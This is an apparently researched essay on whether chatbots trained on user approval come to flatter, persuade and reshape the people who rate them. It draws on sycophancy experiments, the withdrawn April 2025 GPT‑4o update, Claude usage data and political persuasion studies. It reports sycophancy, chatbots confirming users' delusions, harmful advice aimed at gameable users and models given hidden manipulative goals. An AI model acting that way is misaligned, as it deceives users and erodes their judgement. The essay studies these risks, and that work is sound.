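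These results are compatible if people like some agreement but don't want more than ordinary chatbots provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of agreement users like best. In that case, stronger optimisation for average approval would soon stop increasing flattery, which would count against premise 4.

But an average can hide large differences between people. Nearly half of the participants in the three-way choice did not pick the sycophantic chatbot. A system that knew each user well could flatter those who enjoy it and be blunt with everyone else. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do this with simulated users. Testing the same level of flattery on everyone can't show how much approval a system would gain by adjusting it to each person.

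### Weeks of conversation

Chatbots' effects on the people who rate them could build up over repeated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned some to have 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest to no chatbot.

Participants were generally more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from their chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

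People's greater inclination to ask the chatbot for advice could be rewarded shaping, because more use means more ratings. But the difference appeared early and persisted without clearly growing. The weekly question was also about the particular chatbot each person had been using, so the answers may reflect a preference for the sycophantic one rather than a changed view of where to get advice.

The ratings after each session are a more direct test of whether weeks of agreement made people easier to please. If it did, their ratings of the sycophantic chatbot should have risen. People did report feeling more understood over time, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The chatbot getting to know its users can't explain the increase, because its memory was wiped after every conversation. But ratings of how helpful the conversations were, which are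 closer to a thumbs-up, did not rise.

The increase in feeling understood is the experiment's best sign of rewarded shaping, but it is small and could have other explanations, such as people learning how to get better replies. Boredom could also have hidden a rise in the helpfulness ratings. Each group rated only its own chatbot, whereas the test at Google ended with groups with different histories using the same version.

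In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to. They asked participants to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first chosen a person.

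The researchers also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked with an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This suggests that the shift depends on what people discuss, not just on getting used to the software.

This is some of the clearest evidence that chatbots change people in a way that could benefit the chatbots later. But this change doesn't require sycophancy or manipulation. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it kind has learned something about chatbots, but may still want the same things from a conversation. If a company counts return visits, what that person learned raises the count just as a new preference would.

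### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether each could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgment with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

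The researchers found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This category includes cases where Claude confirmed a user's delusion. Severe potential for distortion was rarer for moral judgments, at about 1 in 2,100, and for personal decisions, at about 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

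The automated classifications are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this is a loose test for rare severe cases because a moderate conversation classified as severe would still count as agreement.

A conversation's potential to change a user also doesn't prove that it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, whose expertise and control over prescriptions make it possible to override a patient's wishes, whether or not the doctor does so. A user whose delusion Claude confirmed may have believed it just as firmly the day before. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they generally couldn't see what users had believed beforehand or what they did afterwards. They also couldn't know what those users would have believed if Claude had disagreed.

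In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief; some, for example, told Claude that it had opened their eyes. That is roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures exclude anyone who never returned to the same conversation to report what had happened. They may also include users who thanked Claude for opening their eyes but already believed most of what it told them.

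The researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had above-average thumbs-up rates. The rate was below average when users seemed to regret their actions, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

This pattern suggests that user ratings can discourage harm that users notice, such as a message that ends a friendship, but not false beliefs that they are happy to hold. It is also what we would expect to see if chatbots were rewarded for shaping users, since people who have accepted a falsehood approve of the chatbot that supported it. But the pattern could also arise because users who arrived wanting confirmation were pleased to get it and were the most likely to write that the chatbot had convinced them. People who choose to rate conversations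 may also differ from typical users.

High thumbs-up rates don't necessarily affect training. Anthropic trains a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and uses it to score Claude's replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out the kinds of reply that worried them, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from samples of different sizes.

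Picking from a larger sample is a simple form of stronger optimisation. If the preference model had favoured the worrying replies, they should have been picked more often as the sample grew, but their share hardly changed. Although the preference model didn't discourage them either, the result suggests that optimising for a broader target than raw user approval can remove much of the incentive to produce them.

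### GPT‑4o and its users

Raw user approval had more influence on the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. OpenAI says its main reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened that check, although each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't specifically measure sycophancy.

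The update began to reach users on 24 April. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began to restore an earlier version. In its first statement, the company described the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The episode is good evidence that selecting for user approval can increase sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. But it didn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

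It is poor evidence that the users had changed, because most had the new version for only a few days and the favourable test results came from before the full launch.

The events of August 2025 are more relevant to whether chatbots change their evaluators. OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said paying users would get GPT‑4o back (Fortune, 2026). By 12 August, all paying users could select it again (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had already replaced the April update with a more balanced version, so users were not asking for that update back.

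By then, people had had about 15 months to become attached to GPT‑4o. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that some users' attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. One user described GPT‑4o as a partner and a safe place, but another cancelled a subscription because OpenAI had removed models they relied on for different kinds of work.

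*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) from the campaign to save GPT‑4o expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Other posts were about disrupted work or the loss of choice, and 93 combined attachment with practical dependence. People who post in a campaign are not typical users, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people had become attached.

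The protest also affected later models. OpenAI (2026) reports that some subscribers preferred GPT‑4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. This looks like the slower feedback loop, in which one chatbot affects the next through its users' feedback.

It is uncertain whether GPT‑4o created its users' taste for that style. Someone who calls a chatbot their partner after months of conversation has probably changed in some way, and if that change led them to demand the chatbot's return, the change was rewarded. But nobody had measured these users' preferences before they started using GPT‑4o. People who already liked a warm style would have been the most likely to keep using it and the most upset to lose it.

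When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT‑4o again, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people had to pay for access and select it themselves. The preference for GPT‑4o's style may have faded, or OpenAI's newer models, which it had made warmer by then, may have satisfied it.

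## Do people's other influences keep the effect small?

Critics of Russell's argument expect friends, work, other media and everyday experience to undo most of what a feed or chatbot does to a person. For example, someone who talks to a flattering chatbot for ten minutes a day spends the rest of the day among people who may not flatter them. The critics also expect people to resist messages they don't like. If the critics are right, evaluator-shaping could stay small even if training selects for it.

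### Why mass persuasion usually fails

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are stubborn more often than gullible. He explained in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people compare a new claim with what they already believe. If the two clash, they tend to reject the claim unless they hear a good argument for it or trust the person making it. When people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. When they are tired or distracted, they tend to stop changing their minds altogether.

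Adverts and propaganda rarely come with a long argument or a trusted source. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, review how little they achieve in elections:

- A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero.
- One campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.
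- Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

Simon and Altay also consider AI companions, which might persuade people through friendship instead of advertising. They compare these companions with romantic partners. There is little evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's, and couples agree mostly because people choose partners with similar views. Simon and Altay see no reason to expect a chatbot to be much more persuasive than a partner. They add that people keep coming across opposing views offline and by accident online, so a chatbot that always agrees with someone doesn't cut them off from those views.

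Opinions do sometimes change a great deal. Mercier's example is gay marriage. Support for it grew over the past 40 years partly because people changed their minds, and not only because younger generations were more supportive. He thinks such changes happen when an issue stays prominent for a long time and people hear arguments from family, friends and colleagues. If so, the influences that change people most are ones AI companies don't control.

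### Messages people don't resist

This evidence is mostly about campaigns that struggle to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and found that the difficulty of getting people to receive messages currently makes persuasion by chatbot hard to scale up. That is a serious obstacle for a political party that wants voters to talk to its chatbot. It is much less of one for X or ChatGPT, because their users, who are the evaluators in Russell's argument, open the app themselves.

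On Mercier's account, people also have little protection against agreement. If a chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel, the message fits what they already believe, so they notice no conflict. Simon and Altay expect AI systems to match users' views more than change them, and accept that this could reinforce those views. Something similar happened in the sycophancy experiments, where people became more certain that they had been right.

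When a chatbot does disagree with someone, it can discuss the matter with them, which an advert can't. Mercier said that changing someone's mind takes a meaningful discussion with a person they have no reason to distrust, and found it hard to imagine this happening on a large scale. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. In experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points. According to Brewminate, Altay called the effects in this research "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns, and closer to those of experts talking to people one on one.

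People were not very vigilant in the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. Of those who opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% supported it by the end. Participants also couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. These results support the objection in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* that Mercier underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception.

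But the researchers paid people to take part, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that people would engage with chatbots the same way outside an experiment, and expects them to avoid or discount information they disagree with. Both responses are plausible, but discounting may limit persuasion less than avoidance does, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

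### How long the changes last

Even when a conversation changes people's views, most of the change fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT‑4o tried to persuade British adults in conversations about political issues. A month later, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

The 2026 experiments followed participants for longer. In September 2026, 2,782 participants answered the same policy questions again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. In a separate experiment, an AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half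 months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

These figures don't fit a steady rate of decay. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far less than the estimated 14% or even the 3% at the bottom of the confidence interval. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the change seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer.

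A small lasting effect could matter if each new conversation added to it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. The closest evidence suggests that repeated exposure has less effect than the sum of the separate exposures' effects. Hundreds of ads barely moved voters, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people wanted to seek advice didn't clearly grow over three weeks. Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook study of like-minded sources, and his colleagues expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale, even with widespread use of AI (*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, 2026).

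Decay also reduces what a system can gain from shaping someone. A change that fades in a month can raise later scores for only a month, unless the system renews it. A feed or chatbot that people use every day has many chances to renew it, and some changes renew themselves, as when people on X kept following the accounts they had started following.

### A simple model of competing pulls

A simple model shows how a constant influence competes with everything else in a person's life. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let x be how far a system has moved someone, from 0 (their view without it) to 1 (where the system would take them if nothing else influenced them). At each step, the system pulls the person towards 1 at rate a, and their other influences pull them back towards 0 at rate b:

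new x = x + a(1 − x) − bx

(These rates are unrelated to the a and b in the earlier formula for the gain from changing someone.) The person stops moving when the two pulls are equal, so that a(1 − x) = bx. This gives a resting point of:

x = a / (a + b)

| Situation | a | b | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| System pulls twice as hard | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
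| Other influences are a third as strong | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Other influences themselves shift nine-tenths as far as the person | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

In the starting case, the critics are right that the effect is small. The person moves a tenth of the way and stays there, no matter how long they use the system. But doubling the system's pull nearly doubles the effect. So strong outside influences can explain why evaluator-shaping is small today, but they don't show that it won't grow with capability.

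The follow-up studies give a rough idea of b. If each step is one day and the system stops pulling, b = 0.03 leaves 40% of a change after 30 days, which matches the one-month results. With b = 0.09, only 6% would remain. But no constant value of b fits both the one-month and ten-month results, so the model probably makes people return to their old views too completely. b also includes both the pull of other people and simple forgetting, which the studies can't separate.

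### When everyone uses the same system

The table's last row drops the assumption that the people around a user stay where they were. It is a special case of a standard model of opinions that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people keep averaging their own opinion with those of the people who influence them, but never entirely let go of where they started:

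new opinion = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × (starting opinion)

Here s is how open a person is to influence. We can add an AI system as one more member of the group, whose opinion is always 1. Suppose every person starts at 0. At each step, a person gives a weight of 0.9 to their own current opinion, 0.081 to their friends' opinions, 0.01 to the system and 0.009 to their starting opinion. The weights on the friends' opinions and the starting opinion add up to the earlier b of 0.09.

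| Who uses the system | Where this person ends up |
|---|---|
| Only this person | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 0.53 |
| Everyone except this person | 0.47 |

If only one person uses the system, their friends' opinions stay near 0 and pull them back. If everyone uses it, their friends' opinions move just as far and no longer pull them back. Only each person's starting opinion still does, so opinions settle at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.009) = 0.53.

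Suppose researchers run a trial on a few scattered people. If they give the system to people whose friends don't use it, they find an effect of 0.10. If they take it away from people whose friends all use it, they find a drop of about 0.05, from 0.53 to 0.47. Yet the system has moved the whole population by 0.53. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram were closer to the second kind of trial, because the researchers changed the feeds of thousands of users while most of their friends kept the ordinary feed.

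Shared effects also take longer to appear. In the model, someone who uses the system alone gets halfway to their resting point in about 7 steps, but a whole population takes about 36. A trial could therefore be long enough to measure the direct effect on each user and still miss most of the total effect.

The real gap may be far smaller, because the example assumes that friends supply a large share of the outside pull. It also depends on the system pulling people in the same direction, as X's algorithm did when it shifted political opinions to the right on average. A sycophantic chatbot often pulls people in different directions. If two people quarrel and each one's chatbot takes their side, the chatbots push them apart, and each still has the other to argue with. But flattery could move everyone the same way by making them more used to it or more willing to take their problems to a chatbot.

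### How much do people rely on AI?

The resting point depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling the system's pull (a) has the same effect as halving the other influences (b). More reliance on AI can raise a and lower b at the same time. Suppose someone doubles their use of a chatbot, raising a from 0.01 to 0.02, and the extra time replaces a third of their other influences, lowering b from 0.09 to 0.06. The resting point rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If the chatbot instead became twice as persuasive, with no change in use, the resting point would rise only to 0.18.

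Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each person. They also suggest that the real-world effects of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it, since the effect of a single conversation mostly fades.

What the chatbot replaces matters for b. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel might otherwise have asked a sister, searched the web or kept the problem to themselves. The chatbot clearly removes another person's influence only if it replaces the sister. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks spent no less time with others, which suggests that chatbots don't quickly replace friends.

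Many young people already turn to AI for personal matters. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most still had someone close who could counter the AI's influence.

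A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This comes closer to showing that chatbots replace other influences, but people who find a chatbot easier to talk to may not talk to their friends any less.

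Estimates of how many adults turn to AI for emotional or social reasons depend heavily on the question asked. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the share of US internet users with significant emotional or social dealings with AI at 27%. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, though 20% of those under 30 do. Reliance also varies by subject. Simon and Altay report that the share of people who use generative AI for news rose from 5% in 2024 to only 7% in 2025.

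None of these figures measures reliance, meaning the share of a person's information and advice that comes from AI. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a haircut and someone who consults it before every decision could both be in the 68%. A single survey also can't show how fast reliance is growing. Researchers would need to ask the same people over several years where they last turned for advice on particular subjects and what they would have done without AI.

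### What would make the reply hold?

The critics' reply is strongest if reliance on AI stays stable, different systems pull people in different directions, and changes fade quickly.

There is good evidence that the effect of a single conversation on political opinions fades quickly. There is much less evidence that changes in tastes, habits and trust in a chatbot fade quickly, and these changes are more likely to affect later ratings. A system that causes them has less need to keep persuading people.

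Variety helps only if the systems differ in how they influence people. A person whose friends use three different chatbots still hears little to counter a bias that all three share. The sycophantic models in the study by Cheng and colleagues came from several companies. Companies that train on similar feedback may well produce models with similar biases.

Stable reliance is the hardest condition to count on, because using AI may lead people to use it more. Shi and colleagues found that a short personal conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time. If that willingness lasts and people act on it, a chatbot's influence could grow without the chatbot becoming more persuasive.

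## Are more capable models better at changing minds?

If people's other influences stay the same, a system that pulls on them twice as hard can move them nearly twice as far. To test whether this pull grows with capability, researchers have told chatbots of different capability levels to argue for a position and measured how far people's opinions moved. Chatbots in everyday use usually aren't told to persuade, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about evaluator-shaping.

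### Size and later training

The largest experiment, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved people about 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also tracked how much of this effect remained after a month.

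The table shows how much various changes added to the effect, with 95% confidence intervals for the estimates that have them.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Ten times more training compute, same later training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Ten times more training compute, developers' own releases | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) |
| Newer version of GPT‑4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
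| Conversation instead of a single written message (GPT‑4o) | 2.94 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, developers' own releases | 0.63 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Training compute is the number of calculations used in a model's first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. The figure of 1.83 comes from open models, which anyone can download. The researchers gave them all the same later training for conversation, so differences in that training can't explain the trend. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 7 points.

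The trend was much weaker among models that companies had prepared for release themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT‑4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT‑4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a 3.5-point gain would take about 160 times as much compute.

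OpenAI's later training therefore seems to have mattered more than scale. Outsiders don't know what the company changed between the two versions, or whether it was trying to affect persuasiveness. Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better data and training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. So the weak trend among released models doesn't show that general ability has stopped mattering.

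### Choosing replies by their effect on people

The reward-model experiment is the most relevant to blind selection. The researchers trained a version of GPT‑4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies. This reward model scored them, and the person saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

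This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points. Llama‑3.1‑8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same, and it didn't need any information about why one reply would work better than another.

Selecting for a score that depends on a change in people can produce more of that change. This supports the idea that stronger optimisation makes a system more influential. But the selection was not fully blind, because the reward model had learned how replies affect beliefs. A much larger model also chose the small chatbot's replies, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can reach that level of influence by itself.

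A simple formula shows what limits this method. If the candidates' effects and the reward model's scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain from one choice is:

gain = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores, and m is how many standard deviations the best candidate typically scores above the average. m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight increase the gain by only 15%. Doubling the 12-candidate gain would take about 1,000 candidates. More accurate predictions or more varied replies would help more than adding candidates.

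The method added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Reinforcement learning could increase persuasion more than this kind of selection because it changes which replies a model tends to write.

Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, although the reward model scored only persuasion. The share was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT‑4o than for the older one. But falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

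The target of selection matters as much as its strength. Using Anthropic's preference model to choose replies from larger samples hardly changed the share of worrying replies, but that model wasn't scoring replies on whether they changed beliefs. Selecting for thumbs-ups falls somewhere between selecting for belief change and ignoring it, since people may approve of a reply whether or not it changed their mind.

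Another method in the 2025 study, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the opposite. They trained a version of Llama‑3.1‑8B in three stages:

1. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade.
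2. They trained it to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. They used pairs of arguments to train it to prefer the one that had changed people's minds more.

In the experiment, 835 US participants each read texts about ten political issues. Text from the second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than text from the first. The third stage added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

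Optimising for persuasion could still be useful, since the preference pairs came from the same dataset as the arguments in the second stage and may have added little. Imitation may have helped more than in the 2025 study because the starting model was trained on conspiracy websites, which left more room for improvement. GPT‑4 did no better than a neutral text, which is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, where a single message from GPT‑4o moved people by about 7 points. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their plan in advance or test newer models, so their study provides little evidence about whether persuasion is improving.

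### What knowing the person adds

Personal information added only 0.43 points in the 2025 study, and no method of using it added more than one point. In the simplest method, the chatbot saw the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the others, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the chatbot or the reward model.

This suggests that a profile doesn't make a chatbot far more persuasive, at least on political issues. It is weaker evidence about whether knowing more about a person helps in general. A chatbot without a profile can still learn what someone thinks by talking to them, so the experiment measured only the benefit of knowing more at the start. Nine details and a short explanation are also much less than a chatbot could remember from months of conversations about someone's health, work and family.

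Political persuasion may also be a poor test of how much it helps a chatbot to know about individual users. The same facts about a tax can persuade many different people, so the chatbot has little reason to change its approach from one person to the next. When a chatbot is scored on users' approval, people may want different things from a reply. The simulated chatbots that gave harmful advice mainly to gameable users benefited from knowing which users to treat differently, and the political experiments hardly tested that benefit.

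### Did newer models gain?

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in two rounds, in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college tuition fees.

In the first round, the chatbots increased the share of people who took their side by 20.3 percentage points on tuition, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the increase was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study. Older research using Claude 3.5 in a similar setting found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign adverts. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

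Their data allow a more direct check. The second round used a different mix of people and arguments, so the raw effects can't be compared between rounds. But Grok 4 took part in both, so each of the other models can be compared with it in the same round. The table shows the difference from Grok 4 in percentage points, averaged across issues.

| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
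| Anthropic | +3.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) | +6.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | +1.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | +2.9 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −0.4 (GPT‑4.1) | +3.8 (GPT‑5) |

All three companies' newer models did better against Grok 4 than their older ones. This fits the claim that persuasion improves with capability, but the evidence is weak. The margin of error on each improvement is roughly 4 points, about as large as the improvements themselves. Grok 4 may also have been at a disadvantage with the new mix of people and arguments.

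Persuasiveness clearly depends on more than general ability. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Yet Grok 4 ranked at or near the bottom for persuasion in both rounds.

Instructions also made a large difference. GPT‑5 gained 20.4 points when the researchers simply told it to persuade, but only 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. That 9.4-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in that round. The information instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. A comparison based on one instruction could therefore easily rank the models wrongly.

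### Why AI beat expert humans

The 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months also compared AI with human persuaders. The humans included champion debaters and professional canvassers, who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4. The humans and the models all argued by text about the same ten British policies.

AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying their own conversations and practising against the AI, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

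The AI's lead over coached debaters in political persuasion disappeared when the researchers made its replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the shorter, slower replies, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

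This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver rather than a deeper understanding of people. If so, the advantage may be hard to extend. Across the study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If tripling the number from 12 to 37 adds about 4 points, another 4 would take about 110 claims, or one every eight seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. More capable models would probably need to choose better claims or find another way to persuade people.

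The AI's average effect in the main experiments was 13.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the best model in the 2025 study. The increase may not reflect progress in the models, because the newer study used only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen expecting to argue them well. It also told every model to use information, which had increased persuasion in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, ahead of the older Opus 4.1, which is some evidence of progress within one family. Establishing a reliable trend would require testing old and new models on the same people and issues, with several instructions for each model.

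### Influence nobody asked for

Ability limits how much a chatbot can influence people, but training and instructions affect how much of that ability it uses. Suppose a model can shift people's views by 10 points when told to, and its everyday replies use a tenth of that ability, so they shift views by 1 point. Ten times more compute would raise these figures to about 11.6 and 1.16 if the share stayed the same. Training that doubled the share would raise the everyday shift from 1 point to 2 without making the model more capable.

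Nobody has measured that share. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. They simulated 6,000 conversations, using questions adapted from Reddit and five models, including GPT‑5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another language model labelled 7,654 of the 7,657 replies from chatbots without that instruction as using at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions.

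The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds because the definition is very broad. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies. Encouragement also counts, as does telling someone with depression how many other people have had it. A good explanation or a kind reply could easily contain several techniques. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the users were simulated.

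When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing (presenting facts in a way that favours one conclusion) became 18.4 percentage points more common than in everyday replies. Encouraging the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. Everyday replies therefore differ from those in persuasion experiments in more than strength, because they leave more of the thinking to the user.

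The number of manipulative techniques a model uses is also a poor predictor of how much it changes beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some versions had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and were told not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the versions told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the others. Both kinds of version changed more beliefs than a set of information cards did, but the difference between the two was not significant.

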